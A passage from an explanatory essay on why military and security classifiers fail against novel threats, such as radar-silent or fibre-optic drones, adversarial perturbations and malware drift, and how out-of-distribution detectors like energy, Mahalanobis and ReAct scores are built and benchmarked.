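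Andrle was guessing at the cause, and the public account includes no signal data that could confirm it. The failure was mild because the F-35 flagged the object as something it could not identify, and specialists then updated the jet's data. According to *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (Trevithick, 2026), the aircraft still relies on a built-in threat library, so it could leave the signal unidentified. A closed-set classifier would have named a known radar, and unless it happened to choose SA-20, the pilot would have seen a wrong label instead of a warning.

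The difference is starting to matter more in practice. Trevithick reports that Lockheed Martin, the F-35's manufacturer, has flight-tested a learned model that resolves ambiguous radar signals and shows its own identification on the pilot's display. In the test, the pilot also saw the older system's answer. Trevithick doesn't say whether the new model can answer "unknown".

### Removing the signal

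A sensor that relies on a particular emission fails when the opponent stops emitting it. Many small drones receive commands and send back video by radio, and detectors near the front listen for those signals. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable that carries both, so it gives off no radio control signal.

A radio classifier receives no input from a drone that emits no radio signal, so it misses the drone rather than misidentifying it. Its accuracy on the drones whose signals it does receive stays the same, and so does its test score. A method that flags unfamiliar inputs cannot help, since there is no input to flag. Shaya's radar images and the aircraft photographs of Chen and colleagues always gave the classifier an input, so experiments of that kind don't test this failure.

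The defender can switch to a signal that the drone still gives off. Defence Blog's *Ukraine's FENEK acoustic system now detects cruise missiles* lists fibre-optic drones among the threats prioritised by the developer of FENEK, another acoustic system. dev.ua's *Ukrainian company ZVOOK has created an acoustic sensor to detect FPV drones* reports that the makers of Zvook have announced a small sensor that recognises these drones by their noise, at a claimed range of 150 to 450 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 150 metres in about 5 seconds and 450 metres in about 16.

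*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes how Serbian forces unexpectedly limited when their missile radars transmitted during NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. When a radar is switched off, a warning receiver has no signal to match against its library, even if the library describes that radar perfectly.

### Resembling something harmless

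A weapon can also pass for a friendly or harmless object. This was the first explanation for the attack on Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan, where a drone killed three American soldiers on 28 January 2024. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) reported that, in the preliminary view of two unnamed officials, the crew may have confused the attacking drone with an American one returning to the base at about the same time.

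Later accounts do not support the first version well. In February 2024, officials quoted in The Spokesman-Review said the drone had probably flown too low for detection. The Army's own investigation, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained in heavily redacted form, differs from both. A minute after the American drone finished its surveillance flight, an unknown object appeared on the screen, approaching from the south. The watch team and its camera were following the American drone as it landed. Nobody assessed the object, and the explosion came four minutes later.

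The crew told investigators they had not seen the drone on their screens. They described two objects they had taken for birds or judged too distant to matter. The investigators blamed a failure to "interrogate or assess" the unidentified aircraft, along with exhaustion, poor training and confusion about who could give orders. The attackers may have timed the strike for the landing, but that is conjecture.

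Tower 22 is weak evidence about classifiers because the base's radars did not classify objects as drones or anything else. If the investigation is right, the system displayed the object as unknown and the people watching the display did not follow up. The case does show how an opponent could benefit from the timing of friendly flights without building anything new, and that marking an object as unknown helps only if someone acts on it.

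### Eight types of novelty

DARPA has tried to list such changes more systematically. Its SAIL-ON programme develops AI agents that can cope with situations absent from their training, and a working group in the programme sorted novelty into eight types. Chadwick and colleagues, most of them at a US Navy research centre, applied the types to a simulated mission in which an AI agent controls a fighter jet that must destroy an ammunition store while avoiding two surface-to-air missile launchers.

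| Type | What is new | Example in the mission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | Things without goals of their own | A civilian town near the target |
| Agents | Actors with goals, or their abilities | Missiles with a longer range |
| Actions | What an actor can do | A launcher becomes mobile, or is really a decoy |
| Relations | Fixed relations between several things | A launcher stands on more difficult terrain |
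| Interactions | How actors affect each other | A launcher moves towards the jet |
| Rules | Limits that apply to everyone | A no-fire zone |
| Goals | What the opponent wants | The launchers hunt the jet instead of guarding the store |
| Events | Changes outside the actors' control | An enemy fighter appears midway |

The list sorts changes by what is different in the world, and some of these changes may not affect what a sensor picks up. A launcher whose missiles have gained range may look the same as before, so a classifier would label it correctly and the jet would still fly into range. In the paper's illustration, the agent doesn't notice that anything has changed and keeps sending aircraft to their destruction. A decoy launcher also looks the same, but the classifier's label is wrong. Decoys can also corrupt the recorded outcome of an engagement. If the launchers' goals change, the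 label is still correct, but the old response may be useless.

Most research on unfamiliar inputs concerns the first two types, new objects and new actors, and only those that look different. Chadwick and colleagues also point out that not every novelty matters. If an agent has learned that missiles reach at most 50 km and meets one that reaches 51 km, the case is new by definition but unlikely to affect the mission. They call this a nuisance novelty. Operators would soon stop trusting a detector that raised an alarm for every such case.

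The paper is mainly a plan for experiments. It gives no figures for how often agents fail on each type, and it says that some changes fit several types. The best public data on what happens when opponents adapt over years come from computer security.

### Twelve years of malware

People who write malware test it against the programs meant to detect it. They disguise their code, swap one system function for another, or corrupt the file that describes an app to the phone. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 to measure how detectors' performance changes over time. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus products had flagged it and as harmless if none had, and discarded the rest.

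They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014 and held back the last month of each year as an ordinary test. They then tested the same detectors on later apps without retraining them. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees. It did slightly better than the other three at catching malware in every period.

| Apps tested | Malware that the detector missed | Harmless apps that it flagged |
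| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-back months, 2013–2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The miss rate rose from one in sixty to almost two in three, while false alarms halved. The detector was classifying more and more inputs as harmless. Anyone judging it by complaints about false alarms would have thought it was improving. Air defence crews would face the same problem if they noticed false alarms at once and misses only after an explosion, or never.

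Results varied widely around these averages from year to year, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points in the last period. The averages also depend on the data. On an older collection of Android apps, Haque and colleagues found that LightGBM missed 22% of malware in the first year after training, 48% in the next and 45% in the four years after that. *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two widely used Android datasets over the same period and found striking differences in how well detectors performed. *TESSERACT* (2024), the influential study its title refers to, found that biased tests had distorted earlier published results and set out rules for testing detectors on data newer than their training data. It is well established that detectors get worse over time, but no single rate of decline would apply to other software, let alone to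 missiles.

The opponent does not cause all of this drift. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) compared the features of apps from each year with those of 2013 in *McNdroid*, separately for malware and for harmless apps. The harmless apps had changed more. Google updates Android and developers adopt new tools, which changes harmless apps and probably much malware too, whether or not its writers are trying to evade detection. The 64% therefore includes both natural drift and evasion, and neither study separates the two. Their proportions may well be different in air defence. Airliners change slowly, and an opponent at war has strong reasons to change quickly, but a new missile takes far longer to build than a new version of an app.

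Kamol and colleagues also tested whether several views of the same object help, as several sensors might. They described each app by its declared properties, its behaviour when run and the structure of its code. With the declared properties alone, a LightGBM classifier trained on apps from 2013 had an F1 score of 91.6 on apps from 2014, but only 35.7 on apps from 2018 onwards. An F1 score of 100 means no misses and no false alarms. A combination of views raised the score on the later apps to 47.9, still far below the 2014 score.

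Classifiers that the team trained separately on each of the three views also stopped agreeing. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement fell from 0.77 in 2014 to slightly below zero in 2024. Disagreement between sensors could in principle warn that the data have shifted, but it also makes a combined answer harder to trust.

A network intrusion detector can miss nearly all attacks of a kind absent from its training data. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a detector trained on network traffic from Monday to Thursday then classified Friday's traffic. The earlier days contained no traffic from bots (hijacked computers under remote control), and the detector missed all 329 cases on Friday. It found 0.1% of port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for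 open entrances. It found 18.2% of the floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a server. The training data included floods, but from different tools.

Researchers had staged these attacks for a public dataset, so the attacks changed on a schedule rather than because an enemy was looking for weaknesses. The detector still failed almost completely within a week. It tended to label an attack "harmless" if it was unlike any recorded one. A threat classifier with types such as "airliner" or "bird" can mislabel a new weapon in the same way.

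Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann (2025) found in *MAWIFlow Benchmark* that, on real internet traffic, detectors based on decision trees did well on data from the training period but lost much of their accuracy on later data, while a neural network that processes sequences lost less. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a study of intrusion and malware data for the US Air Force, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) point out that if only recent data are useful, there are fewer data to train on, which limits how good the model can become.

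### Crafted perturbations are a different problem

Much of the research on fooling classifiers concerns small changes that an attacker calculates from the classifier itself. The attacker works out how each pixel of an image affects the classifier's error, then shifts many pixels slightly to increase that error. The altered image, called an adversarial example, may look unchanged to a person.

These attacks work very well in computer tests. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues trained a simple image classifier to 73% accuracy. An attacker who knew everything about the classifier could reduce this to 8%. Without knowing its design or training data, an attacker could still reduce accuracy to 18% by building a stand-in classifier and using it to calculate the changes to the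 images.

In the field, an attacker can rarely alter the pixels inside an enemy's sensor, so they usually have to put paint, stickers or reflectors on the object. Zhang and colleagues conclude that using these attacks to hide objects poses less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because the attacks require a lot of knowledge and are hard to deliver. Ordinary methods are often cheaper and more effective. The researchers studied only attacks that hide objects and left decoys for later work.

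The methods described above are ordinary in this sense. A calculated pattern targets one model, although it sometimes works on similar ones, and retraining can often defeat that pattern. A fibre-optic cable defeats every detector that relies on the drone's radio control signal, and whoever fits it doesn't need to know anything about the models.

The two problems can still add up. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) measured both on Android malware detectors. As the gap between training and test data grew, the detectors became less accurate on both ordinary apps and apps whose features the researchers had perturbed. In some set-ups, the share of successful attacks also rose. Retraining on newer data reduced the loss of accuracy but did not eliminate it.

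## How detectors of unfamiliar inputs work

Developers can leave a closed-set classifier unchanged and run a second program beside it, a detector, which checks whether the input resembles the training data. The classifier might label a new missile "fighter" while the detector warns the operator not to rely on that label.

### A score and a threshold

The detector computes a single number for each input, the OOD score (OOD stands for out-of-distribution), and compares it with a threshold. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that covers about 40 detection methods, write the rule as

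flag x if S(x) ≥ λ

where S is the scoring function and λ the threshold. The methods differ mainly in how they compute S.

Developers can set the threshold λ using only recordings of known types, preferably recordings the classifier did not train on. They compute the score for each recording and choose λ so that most scores fall below it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) gives 95% as a typical share. This method suits air defence because nobody has recordings of a weapon that has not appeared yet. But it controls only the false alarm rate, which will be about 5% for familiar objects that resemble the recordings. It does not control the share of new weapons that the detector catches, which could be anything from none to all.

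### Scores from the classifier's own output

The simplest score uses the classifier's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, took the highest softmax probability and treated low values as a sign of an unfamiliar input:

S(x) = −max p(type k)

They knew that this probability is a poor measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, it gave the noise an average probability of 91%. But when they paired real digits with noise at random, the digit had the higher probability in 90% of pairs. The score can therefore work even when every probability is too high, as long as familiar inputs tend to get higher probabilities than unfamiliar ones.

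In the earlier one-feature example, the logits were *x*, *x*/2 and 0, and objects of the first type had values of *x* around 2. Suppose those values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then the 5% of these objects with the lowest probability have *x* below about 1.2, where the probability is 0.54. A threshold of 0.54 flags an object at *x* = 0, which gets a probability of 0.33, but passes one at *x* = 8, which gets 0.98.

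Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps information the softmax discards. They call it the energy:

E(x) = −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The full formula has a scaling parameter, which is usually 1. The logits 8, 4 and 0 give the same softmax probabilities as −8, −12 and −16, but the energy is −8.0 for the first set and +8.0 for the second. High energy means all the logits are low, so no type fits well. The detector therefore flags inputs whose energy exceeds the threshold. This works because training tends to lower the energy of the training examples.

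In one example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle gave a familiar photograph a softmax score of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99. The energies were −11.2 and −7.1, which are much easier to tell apart. Liu and colleagues also tested both scores on six collections of unfamiliar images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. On average, 51% of the unfamiliar images passed as familiar with the softmax score and 33% with the energy score.

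The energy score also fails at *x* = 8 in the one-feature example. The energy is −2.4 at *x* = 2 and −8.0 at *x* = 8, so the object at 8 is scored as much more familiar than a typical one. The energy here is lowest where there are no data, although Liu and colleagues describe it as theoretically aligned with the density of the data. Training lowers the energy at the recorded examples, but ordinary training does not keep it high elsewhere. Their remedy, which cut the 33% to 3%, is to continue training on a large collection of other images and penalise low energy on those. To do the same for weapons, developers would have to find recordings that represent unfamiliar inputs.

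### Distance from the recordings

Another family of scores measures how far an input lies from the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the features *f*(*x*), the numbers that a network computes just before the logits. For each type *k* they calculated the average features μ_k of its training examples. They also calculated a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all types, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest average:

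S(x) = min over k of (f(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_k)

With one feature, this is the square of the number of standard deviations between the object and the average. In the example, *x* = 8 lies (8 − 2) / 0.5 = 12 standard deviations from the first type's average. If the other two types lie at lower values of *x*, the first type is also the nearest. About 95% of the first type's objects lie within two standard deviations of its average, so a threshold at that distance easily flags the object.

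| x | Highest probability | Energy | Standard deviations from the first type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.67 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −4.1 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.98 | −8.0 | 12 |

The covariance matters once there are several features. Suppose the faster aircraft of some type also tend to fly higher, with a correlation of 0.9 between speed and altitude. An aircraft two standard deviations above average in both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. One that is equally fast but two standard deviations below average in altitude has a distance of 8.9, although neither value is unusual by itself.

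In one test, Lee and colleagues accepted 95% of familiar images and caught 90.9% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method. Their formula assumes that the features of each type form a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Nearest-neighbour distance drops that assumption. The developers store the features of the training examples, and the score is the distance from the new input to the *k*-th closest of them:

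S(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x_(k))‖

This is almost the same as retrieving the most similar engagement record, except that the detector uses only the distance to the record, not the record's contents. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, the search takes milliseconds even with billions of stored images, so speed need not rule out the method.

Neither distance helps if the network gives a new weapon the same features as an old one.

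### Reshaping the features first

Some methods alter the features before computing a score, usually the energy. *ReAct* (2021) started from the observation that unfamiliar inputs often produce a few extremely large features. These can raise a logit as much as a real match would. The method therefore caps every feature at a value *c*:

new feature = min(old feature, c)

Developers set the cap *c* from familiar data, for example at the 90th percentile of feature values. Suppose a logit is the sum of ten features. A familiar object has a value of 1 for each, so its logit is 10. An unfamiliar object has one feature at 12 and the rest at 0, so its logit is 12 and it looks more familiar than the familiar object. With a cap of 2, the familiar object's logit stays at 10, while the unfamiliar object's falls to 2.

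The cap does not fix the one-feature example. If *c* is the level that 90% of the first type stays below, it is about 2.6. The object at *x* = 8 then gets the same energy as one at 2.6, which is about −2.9. That is much closer to the typical −2.4 but still lower, so the object still scores as more familiar than a typical one. Capping helps when a few features are extreme and the others are weak, but this example has only one feature.

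Later methods use more flexible curves. VRA also sets small features to zero and shifts the middle ones, which takes three parameters. PLF joins three straight lines and takes seven. More parameters let the curve separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs better, but they also make it easier to fit whichever unfamiliar examples the developers used for tuning.

### Measuring a detector

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar objects score 1, 2 and 3 and two new ones score 2.5 and 4. The new object has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect detector would score 1, and guessing would give 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate new objects as more familiar than known ones, as the softmax and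 energy scores do at *x* = 8.

AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, but an operator has to use one. Many papers therefore also report a false alarm rate, the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. This is a laboratory measure, because setting that threshold requires having the unfamiliar inputs. The usual abbreviation, FPR95, is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues use it in this sense, while Liu and colleagues use it for the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

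The OpenOOD benchmark tests all these scores on the same networks. Its "near" collections of unfamiliar images resemble the training images more than its "far" collections do. For the ten-type network, the near images show other everyday objects, and the far ones include digits, textures and landscapes. For the 1,000-type network, Zhang and colleagues sorted the collections by how difficult they were to detect, so detection results are lower on the near collections by design.

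| Score | 10 types, near | 10 types, far | 1,000 types, near | 1,000 types, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ReAct with energy | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is "no single winner", and the ranking of scores differs from one dataset to the next. The oldest score remains competitive. Mahalanobis distance, clearly the best choice in the one-feature example, does worst here and performs close to chance on the hardest images.

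The likely reason is that unfamiliar images seldom behave like the object at *x* = 8. Pearce and colleagues found that they often produce weak features. This makes them more like an object at *x* = 0, where the softmax and energy scores both work. A missile much faster than any recorded one could be more like the object at *x* = 8, so image benchmarks are a poor guide to which score an air defence system should use.

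### An unknown base station

Tests on radio signals come closer to the military case. Most use phone or WiFi signals because, as White and colleagues point out, there are few public recordings of real radars. In *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026), Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, who work at the research centre of the US defence company RTX, used POWDER, a public set of recordings from four mobile phone base stations in Salt Lake City. The stations used the same model of radio and sent standard 4G signals, which one fixed receiver recorded on two days.

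The classifier learned six classes, one for each of three stations on each of two days. The fourth station was the unknown. The team tested ReAct, VRA and PLF, each with the energy score, and tuned each in two ways. One way used the unknown station's signals from the other of the two days, which a defender would not normally have.

The other way used no signals from the unknown station. The team trained six extra networks, each on four of the six known classes, and treated the other two as stand-ins for the unknown. They chose the parameters that gave the best average detection of the stand-ins and applied them to the original network. In the table, "false alarms" means the share of known signals flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unknown ones.

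| Detector | Tuned on | Day 1: AUROC | Day 1: false alarms | Day 2: AUROC | Day 2: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | unknown station | 0.876 | 48% | 0.534 | 66% |
| ReAct | stand-ins | 0.931 | 30% | 0.497 | 69% |
| VRA | unknown station | 0.866 | 44% | 0.706 | 57% |
| VRA | stand-ins | 0.950 | 13% | 0.696 | 57% |
| PLF | unknown station | 0.450 | 99.5% | 0.757 | 54% |
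| PLF | stand-ins | 0.932 | 17% | 0.758 | 58% |

On day 1, tuning on stand-ins worked better than tuning on real examples of the unknown station. PLF, for example, did worse than guessing on the station's day 1 signals when its seven parameters were fitted to the same station's signals from day 2. AUROC alone is not enough to judge a detector. With stand-ins on day 1, ReAct and PLF both had an AUROC of 0.93, but ReAct raised nearly twice as many false alarms.

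Performance differed more between the days than between most detectors. The best detector on day 1 scored 0.950, but its score fell to 0.696 on day 2 against the same transmitter. On day 2, catching 95% of the unknown signals with any of the detectors meant false alarms on at least 54% of the known ones. Tuning made little difference that day. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi suggest that the network's features for the unknown station overlapped more with those of the known stations on day 2.

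The reported results for both days together look much better. With stand-ins, the AUROC was 0.858 for ReAct, 0.907 for VRA and 0.902 for PLF. But these scores mostly reflect the better results from day 1, because the recordings contain five times as many signals from day 1 as from day 2. An AUROC over mixed unknown inputs is the average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of inputs. For PLF that gives 5/6 × 0.932 + 1/6 × 0.758 = 0.903, almost exactly the reported figure.

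For comparison, the team trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal and reconstructs it, and used the reconstruction error as the score. Its AUROC was 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. A detector can therefore fail even when its designers have a plausible reason to expect it to work.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) developed the stand-in method on images in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*. They found that the choice of tuning data could change which detector performed best. The method helped most with detectors that have many parameters. In one case, a PLF detector had an AUROC of 0.52 on handwritten digits when tuned on random noise and 0.79 when tuned on stand-ins. Nearest-neighbour distance has only one parameter, the number of neighbours, and its results barely changed on the ten-type network.

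Mondal and colleagues reason that omitted classes lie close to the remaining ones, so a detector that can tell the two apart should also catch inputs that differ more. For a threat library, this would mean leaving out some known missiles and tuning the detector to notice them. This would prepare the detector for a new weapon that differs from the known types about as much as they differ from each other. A weapon modelled closely on a known type could be harder to detect than any of the omitted missiles.

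The unknown station in POWDER is strictly a new class, but it is very different from a new weapon. A new radar or missile seeker would probably differ from known ones in its waveform as well as in tiny hardware flaws, which should make it easier to detect than a fourth copy of the same radio. However, each station transmitted from its own site, so the signal's path to the receiver may have helped to distinguish the stations, and nobody was trying to make the fourth station resemble the others. Only one station was used as the unknown, so the results could be quite different with another.

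### When the message hides the transmitter

*Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* shows how much a result can depend on what the transmitters send. The researchers describe a received signal as the sum of two parts:

signal = message + fingerprint

A transmitter's fingerprint comes from flaws in its hardware and is much weaker than the message. If every transmitter sends the same message, subtracting one signal from another cancels the message and leaves the difference between the fingerprints. If the messages differ, their difference remains too and hides the much smaller difference between the fingerprints.

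The researchers tested both cases. In the first, they used the fixed opening sequence of signals from six WiFi devices and treated each device in turn as the unknown one. In the second, they used recordings of 16 transmitters sending different messages and treated two at a time as unknown. The networks learned their features without labels or any signals from the unknown devices.

The detector groups the features of the training signals into clusters and scores a new signal against the nearest one. The score is the share of that cluster's training signals that lie closer to its centre than the new signal does. A score above 0.95 raises an alarm, so the threshold depends only on training data.

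With identical messages, the best AUROC was 0.993, and a simple linear method with far fewer parameters reached 0.987. With different messages, no method exceeded about 0.51 on the raw signal. The researchers then converted each signal into a picture that records how often each combination of signal values occurs but not in what order. This removes much of the message, and the best AUROC rose to 0.715.

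These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers measured performance every 15 rounds of training, on test data that included the unknown transmitters, and reported the best result. A defender could not select a detector this way before the new transmitter appeared.

The unknown here was another transmitter in the same collection, which is again a new class but much less novel than a new weapon. The result with different messages is probably more relevant to modern radars. White and colleagues note that software-defined radars can change their parameters from one pulse to the next, so a defender cannot count on a fixed sequence that makes two radars easy to compare.

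### Uncertainty about known radar pulses

*ELC* (Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos, 2026), a study with funding from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, built the uncertainty estimate into a radar classifier. Like Bhutia and colleagues' aircraft classifier, the radar classifier uses the theory of evidence. The last part of the network stores 20 prototypes, or typical examples, for each pulse type. The closer a prototype is to the new pulse, the more strongly it supports its types. The program combines this support and assigns the rest to "any of the known types".

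Suppose the classifier assigns 0.6 to type A, 0.1 to type B and 0.3 to "any". If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected value of answering "A" lies between 0.6 (if none of the 0.3 belongs to A) and 0.9 (if all of it does). The team's cautious setting weights the lower figure by 0.9 and the higher by 0.1, which gives an expected value of 0.63 and an uncertainty of 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. A pulse far from every prototype would leave nearly everything in "any", and its uncertainty would be about 0.9. In principle, then, this classifier should assign high uncertainty to an object like the one at *x* = 8.

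Rabie and colleagues tested whether rejecting a classifier's uncertain answers makes the remaining ones more accurate. They used two sets of simulated radar pulses, each with five types, and added noise of varying strength. At the noisiest setting, −20 decibels, the noise is 100 times as powerful as the signal. A threshold that rejected about a fifth of all pulses raised accuracy on the accepted pulses by up to 46% at that setting on one dataset. Over all noise levels, accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.0% on that dataset and from 95.2% to 99.7% on the other. The gains come from declining to answer in doubtful cases, and the team points out that the classifier itself is no better. Since one threshold covers all noise levels, it may reject far more than a fifth of the noisiest pulses.

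Every pulse in the test belonged to a type that the classifier had learned, and noise made some pulses difficult to classify. The experiment shows that the uncertainty estimate can identify probable mistakes on faint signals. It does not cover the case where a new radar sends a strong, clean signal that happens to lie near a prototype of an old one.

Researchers also disagree on what a detector should flag. Zhang and colleagues hold that an ideal detector would accept a blurry photograph of a dog, because it still shows a dog. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi would flag a known transmitter in a frequency mode missing from the training data, because the classifier's answer may be unreliable. A known missile radar in a war reserve mode would therefore be accepted under the first definition and flagged under the second.

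An out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how unfamiliar an input looks to the detector, not whether the classifier will label it correctly. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a classifier trained on synthetic radar images and tested on real radar images, some from a different viewing geometry, as well as on other pictures and random noise. How unfamiliar a set of images looked to the detector was a poor guide to whether the classifier could still label them. An operator who ignored the labels on all flagged inputs could therefore lose some correct ones.

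## Why these detectors miss what matters most

Most of the detectors described so far score the features or logits of a classifier that has learned only to tell known types apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that this makes the approach unsound, regardless of the formula used. A distance score measures how unusual an input's features are, and a softmax score measures how unsure the classifier is about which known type to choose. Neither score establishes whether the object comes from outside the training distribution, which is what an operator needs to know.

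The measurements often give the right indication, so the detectors do fairly well on many benchmarks. Li and colleagues looked for cases where the measurements fail to do so.

### Dogs that pass as cats

A network trained on small photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of new photographs of them correctly. But the Mahalanobis distance barely separated photographs of dogs from these familiar images, with an AUROC of 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost completely with its features for cats. A network can tell a cat from a truck by its fur or legs, which dogs also have, and the training didn't reward this network for measuring what distinguishes cats from dogs.

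In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled many dogs "truck", and its confidence in those labels was indistinguishable from its confidence in real trucks.

Detectors can also mistake familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones. Some photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, show several objects, so a network may reasonably split its probability between labels. Confidence scores separated these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Similarly, an aircraft that could be either a bomber or an airliner would get a low softmax probability even if the library covered both types well.

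A classifier that separates only three types needs few features, so the dog experiment may exaggerate the problem. But Li and colleagues also tested four networks that had learned all 1,000 ImageNet categories. For each network, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate familiar from unfamiliar photographs using the network's features. A real detector could not be trained this way because it has no examples of the unfamiliar group. On the hardest collection, the oracle still confused many familiar and unfamiliar images that it had not been trained on.

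Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses the same features. This claim is a little too strong, since a more flexible oracle might learn a boundary that a linear one cannot. But a detector without the oracle's examples is unlikely to learn that boundary.

They also measured how much irrelevant features harm the Mahalanobis distance. Using both groups of images, they found the main directions in which the features varied and kept however many gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that helped with one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so developers cannot choose the right ones before they know what the unfamiliar inputs look like.

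Bayes' rule shows what is missing. If a share π of all objects belongs to a new type, the chance that an object with reading *x* is new is

p(new | x) = π p(x | new) / (π p(x | new) + (1 − π) p(x | known))

Past recordings help estimate p(x | known), but nobody has recordings for estimating p(x | new) before the first encounter. In the one-feature example, the first type has values around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose it is the only known type, and an object arrives with *x* = 3. If a new weapon is equally common and has values around 4 with the same spread, the chance that the object is new is 50%. If the new weapon instead has values around 0, the object is almost certainly the known type, but a score based only on the recordings is the same in both cases.

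### A new weapon at x = 2

Suppose a new weapon has the same distribution of *x* as the first type and differs only in engine heat, which the classifier does not measure. Then p(x | new) equals p(x | known), the formula reduces to π, and observing *x* does not help determine whether the object is new.

At *x* = 2, the new weapon gets the same scores as a typical object of the first type. Any score that depends only on *x* has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 here. A threshold that falsely flags 5% of the known type also flags 5% of the new weapons, and neither capping nor tuning can change this.

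The heat might be missing because the sensor never recorded it or because the network discarded it. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, proved a theorem about the second case. Suppose an input has two statistically independent parts and the training task depends only on the first. A network that keeps only the information the task requires will lose the second part entirely, so no score built on its features can detect a new class that differs only in that part. They call this label blindness.

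The theorem concerns networks that learn without type labels, for example by recognising altered copies of the same picture. The same reasoning should apply to a threat classifier whose list of types leaves out the difference in question. Real networks compress less thoroughly than the theorem assumes, and real traits are seldom fully independent, so some useful information may survive by accident.

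To test this, the team took collections of faces, cars and food, withheld a random quarter of the classes in each, and used those classes as the unfamiliar inputs. The same face might therefore appear with both a known and an unknown expression. The table gives the AUROC for four of the detectors, averaged over three runs.

| Detector | Facial expressions | Car models | Dishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
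| Softmax probability, network trained with labels | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbour, network trained without labels | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Reconstruction error of an image generator | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| CLIPN, a model pretrained on captioned pictures | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Labels helped because they made the network measure the kind of trait that distinguished the withheld classes. Even so, the network trained with labels ranked a known car as stranger than an unknown one in about three out of ten pairs. The cars differ by make, model and year, so of the three collections they most resemble successive versions of a weapon.

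Yang and colleagues add that developers cannot collect data from the future, so any dataset of a changing subject is incomplete. Their exceptions include a dataset of Second World War aircraft, because no new types will appear.

### Near and far

The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), like OpenOOD, defines near inputs as new classes similar to the known ones, and far inputs as those that differ greatly in content. New weapons are probably near more often than far, because reusing an airframe or a seeker is usually cheaper and faster than designing a new one, and every missile is subject to the same aerodynamics. The Geran-3, for example, is a jet version of a drone that Ukraine already knew well. An opponent can also make a weapon resemble a known type on purpose. But how near a weapon is depends on the sensor, since a new engine may make a drone sound completely different while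 hardly changing its outline.

Food sorting provides a large test of both kinds. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed more than three million small objects falling through an industrial sorting machine. They trained networks on four tasks, such as distinguishing seven kinds of almond or twelve kinds of wheat, and tested 22 detectors. Near inputs were other foods, and far inputs were things like glass and stones. They also used a third group, which they called extreme, of unrelated photographs from public collections.

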